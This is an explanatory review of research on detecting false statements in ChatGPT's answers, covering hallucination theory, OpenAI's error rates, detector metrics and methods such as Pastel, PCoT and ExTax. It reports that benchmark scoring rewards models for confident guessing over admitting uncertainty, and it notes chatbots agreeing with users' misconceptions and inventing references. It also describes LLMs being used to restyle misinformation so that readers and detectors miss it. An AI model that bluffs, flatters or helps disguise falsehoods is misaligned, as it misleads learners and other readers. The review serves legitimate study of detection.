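# Detecting False and Misleading Text from ChatGPT, and Whether Detection Helps Learners

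## What counts as misinformation in a chatbot's answer, and how detection is measured

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict and generate more of it. Most of what ChatGPT writes is correct and nearly all of it is fluent, so its false statements look much like the true ones around them. Some researchers try to detect false statements with software, based on the wording of a text, signs of uncertainty in the model, or outside sources. Others test whether people notice the errors unaided. Errors are especially hard for students to notice because they ask about things they do not yet know.

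Take an invented but realistic example. A student asks ChatGPT how photosynthesis works and reads this:

> Plants make sugar from carbon dioxide and water, using energy from sunlight. Chlorophyll in the chloroplasts absorbs the light, and the plant uses that energy to make two energy-carrying molecules, ATP and NADPH. The oxygen the plant gives off comes from the carbon dioxide it takes in. In the second stage, the Calvin cycle, the plant uses ATP and NADPH to build sugar.

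The sentence about oxygen is false. The gas comes from water, which the plant splits during the first stage. A reader couldn't detect the error from the wording alone, because the sentence is as specific as those around it and sounds plausible, since carbon dioxide does contain oxygen.

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. The oxygen sentence qualifies, though nobody meant to mislead the student. Disinformation is misinformation that someone produces or spreads in order to deceive. If a prankster had ChatGPT write the same sentence into a fake revision sheet, it would be disinformation. Software that reads only the text could not tell the two cases apart.

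A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces when nobody asked for a falsehood. Researchers disagree about what counts as unsupported. *Innovation* (2026) sets out a theoretical framework in which a fact is anything contained in the body of documents that the training text came from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The definition is convenient for proofs, but a student who learns such a mistake from the model has still learned something false.

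An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the student asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, and ChatGPT replies that the immune system needs vitamin C, that people with a severe deficiency catch infections more easily, and that oranges are rich in it. These statements are all true, but the student will probably conclude that supplements prevent colds, which is false for most people. The answer counts as misinformation, but a checker that assesses each sentence separately will pass it.

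### Falsehood, authorship and the reader's judgement

Veracity classification automatically sorts texts into misinformation and sound information. An AI-text detector instead estimates whether a machine wrote a text, typically from statistical regularities such as how predictable each next word is. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because "fake" can describe both a false story and a machine-written essay.

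A perfect AI-text detector would flag all four sentences of the photosynthesis answer, even though three are true. It would not flag the false sentence about oxygen if a student had written it from memory. Someone using ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote the answer, so the detector doesn't help them decide which sentence to distrust.

A text's style is a poor guide to whether it is true. Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which people use an LLM to rewrite a misleading text, changing its tone, credibility cues or phrasing while keeping its deceptive meaning. A detector that depends on those surface features then misses it.

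Readers' ability to spot misinformation is separate from software's, and only experiments on people can measure it. Software may catch an error that every reader overlooks, or miss one that readers notice. Even a good detector may not help if readers ignore its warnings or trust everything it leaves unmarked.

### Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, trace the problem to both stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of language from a large body of text. The researchers ask how often such a model would err even if every training text were correct.

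They get at this through an easier task. Take a mix of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and sort one kind from the other. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least

2 × (its error rate at sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

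where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays make a good illustration. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about 0.3 percent. A model that missorts 10 percent of birthday statements must then generate wrong birthdays at least 19.7 percent of the time, less δ. And because birthdays follow no pattern, a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

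The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who is one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o without web search, gave the wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Developers then try to remove such errors in a second training stage, called post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

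The account explains errors about birthdays more convincingly than errors about photosynthesis. The source of the oxygen is in every biology textbook and must appear many thousands of times in the training text, so the argument about rare facts predicts few errors there. Kalai and colleagues also allow for other causes, such as mistakes in the training text and models too simple for the pattern they have to learn. Still, their theory suggests that errors should be more common in arbitrary details, such as dates, titles and references, than in the core of a school subject.

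### How often ChatGPT is wrong

On 24 November 2026, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI was moving everyday chats to a version of its GPT-6.2 Sol model. The measurements below cover that model's predecessors and come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. They do not establish a single error rate for today's ChatGPT.

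OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counted how often a new model made any error, and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna all made substantially fewer errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so error rates should be much lower in ordinary use.

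One generation earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that August's update, compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, user-flagged failures, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60 percent fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30 percent fewer on the other two sets. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Luna was the default for free users, who presumably included many students.

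A 60 percent cut doesn't show how often either model is wrong. The latest actual percentages are for the GPT-5 generation. OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on real ChatGPT traffic with web search. The figures for GPT-5.2, from that December, come via the website Aigazine.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | OpenAI, GPT-5 test |
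| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | OpenAI, GPT-5 test |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | OpenAI, GPT-5 test |
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | Aigazine, GPT-5.2 card |
| GPT-5.1 thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | Aigazine, GPT-5.2 card |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | Aigazine, GPT-5.2 card |

GPT-5 thinking appears in two tests. In the later one it made a quarter as many wrong claims but gave one and a half times as many badly wrong answers. Different prompts, a different grader or a later version of the model could each explain the change. Whatever the reason, numbers from different cards should not be plotted as one trend. Error rates also depend on whether claims or answers are counted. In the first test, GPT-5 thinking gave about seven correct claims per answer, so a 4.5 percent error rate for claims means roughly one wrong claim in every three answers, though most of these errors were evidently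 minor.

Web search makes ChatGPT's answers more accurate, but how much more is less clear. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that browses the web, OpenAI reports that its o3 model did better on short factual questions with browsing than without. On public benchmarks of longer factual answers, OpenAI measured error rates between 0.7 and 1.0 percent for GPT-5 thinking with browsing. Its description of the GPT-6 results does not separate answers written with browsing from those written without it. OpenAI also set tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final answers in which the model did not acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. A student who assumes that ChatGPT has looked something up may therefore be wrong, though less often than before.

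All of these are a company's measurements of its own product. Another language model, with web access, graded the GPT-5.6 tests, so the error rates depend on an automatic detector and are affected by its mistakes. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra card how it ran its evaluations.

An outside audit found much worse results. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put health questions to five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and had two experts rate the answers (HealthDay, 2026). The experts judged 49.6 percent of the answers problematic (30 percent somewhat and 19.6 percent highly). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. None produced a fully accurate list of references. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026, but the team had questioned the chatbots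 in February 2025, half a year before GPT-5, so its results do not describe current models.

The audit also measured something different, because the team picked topics where misinformation is common and "problematic" covers more than "false". GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, made a major error in 20.6 percent of answers in OpenAI's own test, which is close to the audit's share of highly problematic answers. The similarity may be chance, since the questions and graders differed, but it suggests that the two sources' results are closer than the headline figure makes them look. In November 2026, *The Biggest Limitations Of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) still listed made-up references among the chatbot's main faults.

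### Measuring a detector

Imagine a detector that examines 100 answers, of which 20 contain a falsehood and 80 are sound.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False answers (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Sound answers (80) | 8 | 72 |

The false negative rate is the share of false texts that the detector misses, here 5 of 20, or 25 percent. The false positive rate is the share of sound texts that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 percent. A stricter setting lowers the false negative rate and usually raises the false positive rate.

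A useless detector can still have high accuracy. Software that flagged nothing would be right about 80 of these 100 answers. For this reason, many researchers report macro F1. An F1 score is calculated for one class of texts. It combines the share of items the detector put in the class that belong there with the share of items belonging there that it found. For false answers, the shares are 15 of 23 and 15 of 20, which gives an F1 of 0.70. For sound answers, they are 72 of 77 and 72 of 80, which gives 0.92. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.81, and counts both classes equally, however rare one is. Software that flags nothing gets 0 for false answers and 0.89 for sound ones, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

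Many detectors give each text a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen false text scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

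Users can't judge from these figures alone how far to trust a single warning, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of examined texts that are false. In the table, the base rate is 20 percent, and 15 of the 23 warnings are correct. If the same detector checked 1,000 claims at the 0.8 percent error rate reported for GPT-5.2, eight claims would be false and the detector would catch six of them. It would also flag about 99 of the 992 true claims, so only around 6 percent of its warnings would be correct, even though its false negative and false positive rates had not changed. As chatbots improve, a detector therefore has to become more accurate for its warnings to remain useful.

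Researchers often build their test sets with equal numbers of true and false items, which makes the scores easy to compare but doesn't show much about how well misinformation can be detected in a chatbot's answers.

### Why learners are a special case

Readers also have error rates. A biology teacher will probably notice the error in the photosynthesis answer's sentence about oxygen, because it contradicts something the teacher knows. The student can't check the sentence that way, because the knowledge needed to spot the error is what the student came to ChatGPT to get. In an experiment with a statistics chatbot, learners missed most of the errors that researchers had planted.

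Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in a written exam. Unlike the teacher grading that exam, who has the answer key, ChatGPT's reader often asked the question because they did not know the answer.

A student who doesn't know the subject can judge little more than whether an answer is clear, specific and confident, and whether it fits what they already believe. The oxygen sentence meets all of these criteria. Parvez also lists a tendency to agree with the user among ChatGPT's faults, so a student who puts a misconception into the question may have it confirmed.

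Doubting every sentence doesn't help a student tell which ones are false. It brings the false negative rate to zero but the false positive rate to 100 percent, so the student rejects three true statements about photosynthesis along with the false one. Checking each sentence in a textbook would work, but it takes much of the time that asking ChatGPT was supposed to save.

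## Leite and colleagues: judging articles by credibility signals

Journalists and fact-checkers judge an article partly by features such as whether it names its sources, whether its headline fits the story, and whether its tone is calm. Researchers call these features credibility signals. They are only clues to whether an article is true, since many true articles cite no sources. A community group at W3C, the body that sets web standards, has catalogued hundreds of these signals.

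Software can easily count exclamation marks, but deciding whether an article supports its claims takes judgement. Until recently, automating that judgement meant training a separate classifier for each credibility signal on hand-labelled articles. Hardly any such articles exist, and the only dataset with many signals labelled contains 40.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*, get around this shortage by asking an LLM the questions. Their method, Pastel, combines the answers into one verdict on whether the whole article is misinformation, and it learns without human verdicts. The University of Sheffield team posted a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2025.

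### How Pastel works

Pastel starts with nineteen questions about an article. Five are about sourcing, such as whether the article cites studies or quotes experts. Two are about the headline, and most of the rest are about language, including insults, sensationalism and spelling mistakes. The researchers defined every signal so that its presence counts against the article.

A 70-billion-parameter variant of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answers the questions. Each prompt describes the model as an unbiased assistant for verifying news and contains the article's title, its full text and one question, which the model may answer with yes, no or unsure. Each question goes into a fresh prompt, so no answer can influence another.

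A "yes" reply then counts as a vote for misinformation, "no" as a vote for a sound article, and "unsure" as an abstention. Going with the majority, the simplest way to combine the votes, would give a few misspellings as much weight as a complete lack of evidence. It would also in effect double-count overlapping questions, such as those about citing documents and citing experts.

Pastel instead uses a label model, statistical software that estimates how much each vote should count. It bases these estimates on how often the votes agree, without data on which articles are false. Learning from error-prone votes like these rather than from human verdicts is called weak supervision.

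A small invented example shows how this can work. Three signals vote on a large set of articles: missing citations, sensationalism and bad spelling. Assume that they err independently, that each is right more often than not, and that each is equally accurate on true and false articles. Suppose they agree this often:

- missing citations and sensationalism: 74 percent of articles
- missing citations and bad spelling: 58 percent
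- sensationalism and bad spelling: 56 percent

A signal's edge is twice its accuracy minus one, so a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect signal has an edge of 1. Under these assumptions, the product of two signals' edges is twice their agreement rate minus one. That product is 0.48 for missing citations and sensationalism, 0.16 for missing citations and bad spelling, and 0.12 for sensationalism and bad spelling. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the edge for missing citations. That edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90 percent. The same arithmetic gives 80 percent for sensationalism and 60 percent for bad spelling, without anyone having to label which articles were false.

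An article that cites its sources but is sensational and badly spelt gets two votes out of three for misinformation. A vote's proper weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.2 for citations, 1.4 for sensationalism and 0.4 for spelling. The two votes against the article add up to 1.8, less than the 2.2 in its favour. If half of all articles are false, this one has a 40 percent chance of being false, so it passes.

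The real label model does this for nineteen signals at once, and it allows for signals that tend to err together. It assigns a probability to every combination of votes and verdicts:

P(votes, verdicts) = exp(weights × features, added up over all articles) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The features record which signals voted on an article, which votes match its verdict, and which pairs of related signals voted alike. Because the verdicts are unknown, the software adds up the probability over every possible set of verdicts. It then adjusts the weights until the votes that Llama actually cast are as probable as possible. (The formula in the paper leaves out the feature for matching the verdict. The number of weights implies that it belongs there, and without it the votes would carry no information about the verdicts.)

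Agreement among the votes shows only what they have in common. If false articles tend to be sensational, biased and short of citations, that common factor will track falsehood. But it could also be something else, such as a tabloid style that true celebrity gossip shares. The label model can't distinguish these cases, so its labels have to be compared with human ones.

### Results on four news datasets

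Leite and colleagues made that comparison on four English datasets. PolitiFact (691 articles) and FakeNewsAMT (480) contain political news, while GossipCop (17,520) and Celebrity (500) contain entertainment news. Roughly half of the articles in each dataset are false, except in GossipCop, where 22 percent are. Crowdworkers produced the false articles in FakeNewsAMT by rewriting real ones. All four datasets predate ChatGPT's release, so the comparison doesn't cover ChatGPT's answers.

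The scores are macro F1, which counts false and sound articles equally.

| Method | Learns from human verdicts? | PolitiFact | GossipCop | FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the articles | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression on the nineteen answers | Yes | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pastel | No | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
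| Llama, shown its own nineteen answers | No | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama, asked directly | No | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Pastel scored 0.21 higher on average than the same Llama model did when simply asked for a verdict. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 38.3 percent (the rounded averages give 37 percent). Llama's direct verdicts were a weak baseline. On Celebrity, where half of the articles are false, they scored 0.45, while tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

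The logistic regression is a more informative comparison. It weights the same nineteen answers using a simple formula, which the researchers fitted using the human verdicts. It scored 0.79, barely above Pastel, so the label model lost almost nothing by working without those verdicts. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that learned from the full text of labelled articles, reached 0.89. The nineteen answers evidently leave out information in the text, and better weights would not recover it.

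Llama scored only 0.62 when given all nineteen of its own answers and prompted for a verdict, so most of Pastel's advantage comes from the statistical step.

RoBERTa's lead disappeared on articles from datasets it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained RoBERTa and Pastel on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other three. The averages below are grouped by training set.

| Training set | RoBERTa, average on the other three | Pastel, average on the other three |
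|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| GossipCop | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| FakeNewsAMT | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Celebrity | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Leite and colleagues report overall averages of 0.75 for Pastel and 0.46 for RoBERTa, a relative gain of 63 percent. The individual results in the paper average closer to 0.74 and 0.47, a gain of 57 percent. RoBERTa's worst score was 0.21, when it was trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on GossipCop. That is hardly better than the 0.18 it would get by flagging every article. RoBERTa had probably learned to recognise how crowdworkers write. Pastel learns only how to weight nineteen answers, so it is less able to learn such quirks.

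RoBERTa is a weak baseline in this test, though. The two methods that use Llama for the final judgment require no training, so their averages of 0.57 and 0.62 are the same whichever dataset the other methods are trained on. Both beat RoBERTa's 0.46. On the paper's averages, Pastel leads the better of the two by 0.13, which is substantial but much less than the 63 percent figure suggests.

### Which signals mattered

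All nineteen signals turned up more often in false articles than in sound ones. Leite and colleagues ran a chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, on each signal in each dataset. Twelve signals passed in all four. The strongest associations with falsehood were for articles that:

- cite no studies or documents
- have a headline that emphasises something different from the text
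- present no supporting evidence
- are sensational
- cite no experts
- tell a story that no other reputable outlet reported

Some signals worked for only one kind of news. Polarising language and bias were associated with false articles in politics but not consistently in entertainment, while an informal tone and the writer's personal opinions were associated with them only in entertainment.

These associations are with Llama's answers, which nobody checked for accuracy. Llama had no search tool, so its answers about whether other outlets had run a story could only be recall or guesses. Fewer than 10 percent of its answers to any question were "unsure".

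In an ablation study, the researchers removed one signal at a time and retrained the label model. No single signal mattered much. Removing the question about citing documents hurt most, but lowered macro F1 by only 1.1 percent on average. Removing sensationalism lowered it by 0.9 percent, and removing misleading headlines lowered it by 0.7 percent. Eight of the nineteen signals made Pastel slightly worse. Removing polarising language helped most, raising macro F1 by 0.6 percent.

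The question about evidence was one of the eight, although it was among the signals most strongly associated with falsehood. Perhaps it adds little once the answers about documents and experts are counted. Pastel's reliance on many overlapping clues protects it when one clue fails, but not when a false text shows hardly any of them.

### The false articles that Pastel missed

Pastel missed 32.8 percent of false articles on average and wrongly flagged 10.8 percent of sound ones. It did worst on GossipCop, where it missed almost half of the false articles.

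The false articles Pastel caught showed an average of 7.57 signals, and the ones it missed showed 0.91. Some gap is inevitable because Pastel flags articles for having signals, but this one is large. Llama labelled 69 percent of the caught articles sensational and 73 percent as lacking citations, compared with 3 percent and 2 percent of the missed ones. About a third of the false articles therefore looked almost entirely respectable. Pastel also counts a "no" from Llama, meaning that a signal is absent, as evidence that an article is sound, which makes a calm and tidy false article more likely to pass.

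The table applies Pastel's questions to a typical ChatGPT error, the photosynthesis answer that wrongly said the oxygen a plant gives off comes from carbon dioxide. The student's question serves as the answer's title. The replies in the table are plausible examples, not output from a real run.

| Signal | What counts as "yes" | Photosynthesis answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gives no evidence or arguments for its claims | Yes |
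| Document citation | Cites no studies or documents | Yes |
| Expert citation | Cites no experts | Yes |
| Source credibility | Cites sources of low credibility | No |
| Reported by other sources | No other reputable outlet reported the story | Unsure |
| Clickbait | Sensational or misleading title | No |
| Misleading about content | Title and text emphasise different things | No |
| Inference | Makes claims about correlation and causation | Yes, arguably |
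| Explicitly unverified claims | Includes claims it admits are unconfirmed | No |
| Bias | Explicit or implicit bias | No |
| Polarising language | Divides people or ideas into opposed camps | No |
| Personal perspective | Includes the writer's opinions | No |
| Emotional valence | Strongly positive or negative language | No |
| Sensationalism | Aims to stir strong emotions | No |
| Call to action | Tells readers to do something | No |
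| Informal tone | All capitals, or repeated exclamation or question marks | No |
| Incorrect spelling | Significant mistakes in spelling or grammar | No |
| Incivility | Stereotypes groups of people | No |
| Impoliteness | Insults or profanity | No |

That makes four votes for misinformation, fourteen against and one abstention. The final label could still be either one, because three of the four votes for misinformation concern missing sources and evidence, which were among the strongest signals in the news datasets.

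The verdict would be of little use in any case. Changing "carbon dioxide" to "water" in the sentence about oxygen would make the answer correct but leave all nineteen replies the same, so Pastel would have to pass both versions or flag both. Llama might reply differently if it happened to detect the error while answering, say, the question about evidence. But that would depend on the model's knowledge of biology, and one could ask it about the biology directly. Even a correct flag would apply to the whole answer, so the student would not know which of the four sentences to distrust.

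Credibility signals are based on the idea that people write differently when they deceive. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) cites the case of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated stories. Two linguists, Grieve and Woodfield, found that Blair's false articles contained less information and sounded less confident than his genuine ones. Blair was short of facts and had to write without them. An LLM that hallucinates generates false sentences in the same way as true ones, with no intention to deceive, so there is much less reason to expect its style to change.

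The three votes about sources could also mislead. A correct answer without references gets all three votes against it, while a wrong answer with invented references avoids at least two, because Pastel checks whether a text cites documents and experts but not whether they exist. The audit of health answers found that chatbots do invent references. A student who asked ChatGPT to add its sources could therefore make Pastel less likely to flag a false answer.

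Pastel might do better on propaganda that someone asked ChatGPT to write, which may well be sensational or one-sided. It might also suit viral posts that students share. But Leite and colleagues did not test it on either, and they name scientific and health misinformation as areas that still need work.

### What the error rates mean when falsehoods are rare

Suppose a school runs Pastel on 1,000 texts, 5 percent of them false, and Pastel's average error rates are the same as on the news datasets. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured its error rates on such texts.

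Pastel would miss 32.8 percent of the 50 false texts, or 16, and flag the other 34. It would also flag 10.8 percent of the 950 sound texts, or 103. The school would get 137 flags, and only a quarter of them would be right. If half of the 1,000 texts were false, as in most of the test datasets, 336 of the 390 flags, or 86 percent, would be right.

The outcome depends heavily on the false positive rate. With Pastel's error rates on FakeNewsAMT, where it wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of sound articles, 34 flags would be right and 23 wrong. With its error rates on GossipCop, 25 would be right and 125 wrong. A school would not know in advance which dataset its texts resemble.

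Texts without a flag would be somewhat safer, with about 16 of the 863 false, or 1.9 percent instead of 5 percent. This reduction comes mostly from removing texts that look bad, so the remaining falsehoods would be the well-presented ones, which learners are probably least likely to question.

### The Srba survey and the detectors that look for persuasion

The final version of the Srba survey appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2026. It reviews 175 papers on nine categories of signal and describes a fragmented field in which many researchers build detectors for a single signal, such as bias or persuasion, and few combine several. In the preprint, Srba and colleagues present Pastel as a rare example of using LLMs to combine signals. Four of them also co-wrote the Pastel paper, so their assessment is not independent.

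The survey includes some evidence that signals in the text stay useful for longer than signals about who posted it. Ji and colleagues tracked misinformation about climate change and genetically modified organisms on the Chinese platform Weibo, year by year. Sentiment and topic remained useful, but the poster's activity and gender did not correlate with whether climate posts were true. This supports Pastel's reliance on the text alone, though the posts predate ChatGPT.

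Srba and colleagues report that, in their experience, trained models often fall short once deployed because real texts differ from the test data in topic, format or language. They also warn that the public cannot tell when an automatic credibility rating is wrong. The preprint lists machine-generated text as a possible credibility signal but notes that people also use LLMs to translate or to correct their grammar.

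Persuasion has attracted more attention since Pastel. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*, started from psychological research showing that people who learn about persuasive fallacies get better at telling real news from fake. They tried the same lesson on LLMs. PCoT first gives a model definitions of six persuasion strategies and asks which of them a text uses, and why:

- attacking someone's reputation
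- justifying a claim by appeals, for instance to authority or popularity
- oversimplifying
- distracting from the issue
- calling on readers to act or think in a certain way
- using manipulative wording

The model then processes the text again, together with its own analysis, and classifies the text as disinformation or not. Neither PCoT nor Pastel needs labelled examples, but only PCoT uses the LLM to make the final classification.

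The researchers tested five LLMs, including GPT-4o mini, on five datasets of articles and social media posts. They built two of the datasets from articles published in 2024 or later, so that none could have been in the models' training data. PCoT raised the average F1 score from 0.711 to 0.815, a relative gain of 15 percent. On the new articles, the score rose from 0.721 to 0.838, so the improvement did not depend on memorized stories. The 0.711 average also suggests that direct questioning had improved since Llama 2, although the results can't be compared closely with Pastel's because the datasets and the version of F1 differ.

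PCoT shares Pastel's weakness. Its F1 averaged 0.847 on texts where the LLMs found at least one persuasion strategy, but only 0.392 where they found none, hardly above the 0.368 for ordinary prompts. Part of the drop arises because F1 tends to fall when false texts are rarer, as they are in the second group. The models found persuasion in 92 percent of disinformation and 72 percent of credible texts, so if a third of all texts are false, as in the two new datasets, only about one in eight of those without detected persuasion is false. Still, PCoT adds little for such texts, and Modzelewski and colleagues conclude that these texts need fact-checking. The photosynthesis answer belongs in this group because it contains no attack on anyone and no appeal to the reader.

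Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, widened the search to seventeen features. They kept PCoT's six persuasion strategies and added five emotions, such as fear and anger, and six roles a story can assign to people, such as aggressor or sufferer. Four LLMs, including GPT-5 mini, mark which features each training text contains. Where their labels differ, ExTax moves the label towards 0.5, so it learns less from doubtful cases. A small network then learns to recognise the features and combine them with the text itself. Unlike Pastel and PCoT, ExTax learns from human verdicts, in this case on articles and tweets about COVID-19.

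ExTax reached a macro F1 of 0.846 on PCoT's five datasets, compared with 0.822 for PCoT and 0.814 for a plain RoBERTa model. Its advantage came from social media posts (0.955 to PCoT's 0.768), while PCoT did better on articles (0.844 to 0.797). The posts in the test closely resembled ExTax's training data, whereas most of the article collections were new to it. A chatbot's answer is closer in form to an article than to a tweet, so ExTax's higher overall score is no reason to prefer it for checking ChatGPT's answers.

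The extra features also don't solve the problem of rare falsehoods. In one run that Luo and colleagues report in detail, ExTax correctly identified 80.6 percent of false texts and 88.2 percent of sound ones. Applied to the school's 1,000 texts, those rates would give 40 correct flags and 112 wrong ones. ExTax lists the features behind each verdict, which might help a reader decide whether to believe it, but the researchers have not tested this with people.

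Luo and colleagues cite fluent, AI-generated disinformation as a reason for building ExTax, but their main results, like PCoT's, do not separate human-written from machine-written texts. The articles from 2024 onwards may well include some written by an LLM, though no score shows how either detector handled those.

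## Chen and Shu: is misinformation written by ChatGPT harder to spot?

The news articles used to test Pastel were all older than ChatGPT. A chatbot's falsehoods could be harder to spot because it can write in whatever tone readers find credible, or easier if its writing has recognisable patterns. Chen and Shu ran the first direct test in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023). They gave human readers and language models false news written by people and by ChatGPT, and counted how much of each the readers and models detected. Their ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and their best detector was the original GPT-4, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

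### The taxonomy and the dataset

Chen and Shu classify machine-written misinformation by type (such as rumours or clickbait), subject, kind of error, source and intent. They distinguish two kinds of intent: hallucinations, such as invented names and dates in a news item that an ordinary user asked for, are unintended, while other falsehoods are what the user wanted. A user who wants a falsehood may let the model come up with the content, give it a false story to rework, or give it a true story to distort.

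Their dataset, LLMFake, covers all of these situations and contains 13,597 texts. More than 12,000 of them are new versions of human-written false stories about politics, entertainment and COVID-19. ChatGPT and six open models each produced three versions of every story: a paraphrase, a rewrite in a more convincing style, and an article expanded from the story's opening sentences.

These versions are meant to isolate the effect of style. A false story can be hard to spot because its claim is plausible or because its wording inspires trust. If ChatGPT had invented all its own stories, either could have caused a low catch rate. When only the wording changes, any change in the catch rate should come from the wording. For instance, the false statement that plants make oxygen from carbon dioxide could appear in a post full of capital letters or in the tone of a textbook. If readers caught it less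 often in the textbook version, the difference would come from the tone.

To check that ChatGPT's versions kept the original meaning, Chen and Shu converted both sets of texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found that the two sets of embeddings largely overlapped. This is a loose check, since two articles on the same topic can have similar embeddings but different details. The comparison controls for content best with paraphrases and least well with the expanded articles, where ChatGPT had to make up everything after the opening.

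### What ten readers caught

Chen and Shu recruited ten people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The evaluators needed no experience. They labelled each item factual or nonfactual from their own impression of it.

| False news items | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases of human-written items | 38.4% |
| Made by ChatGPT from existing news by adding a chosen kind of error | 34.3% |
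| Invented by ChatGPT on a given subject or of a given type | 33.2% |
| ChatGPT rewrites in a more convincing style | 24.2% |
| Invented by ChatGPT with no restrictions | 21.8% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT from a false opening | 21.4% |
| Hallucinated by ChatGPT | 9.6% |

Paraphrasing made little difference. Four of the ten evaluators caught a larger share of the paraphrases than of the human-written items, and the average gap of 2.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Rewriting had a much clearer effect. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse on the rewrites (p = 0.00009), and all ten did worse on the expanded articles.

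ChatGPT's ordinary wording did not noticeably fool these readers, but a deliberately more convincing style did. The experiment shows that ChatGPT can easily restyle misinformation to make it more deceptive. It doesn't show that machines do this better than people, because it included no human rewrites for comparison, and a skilled human editor might have achieved the same effect.

The 9.6 percent for hallucinated news is the most striking number but the least useful for judging the effect of style, because these were different stories and their errors lay in details such as dates, addresses and quotations. A reader can't tell from the text whether a named official spoke in a named town on Tuesday.

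### What the language models caught

Chen and Shu then tested language models on the texts, without first training the models on labelled examples. GPT-4 detected 10 percent of the hallucinated news and GPT-3.5 detected none. On ChatGPT's misinformation in general, GPT-4 did better than the human evaluators and GPT-3.5 did worse.

The table shows how often GPT-4 caught each version when it had to answer directly.

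| Subject of the false news | Written by people | Paraphrase | Rewrite | Expanded article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| COVID-19 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| Entertainment | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

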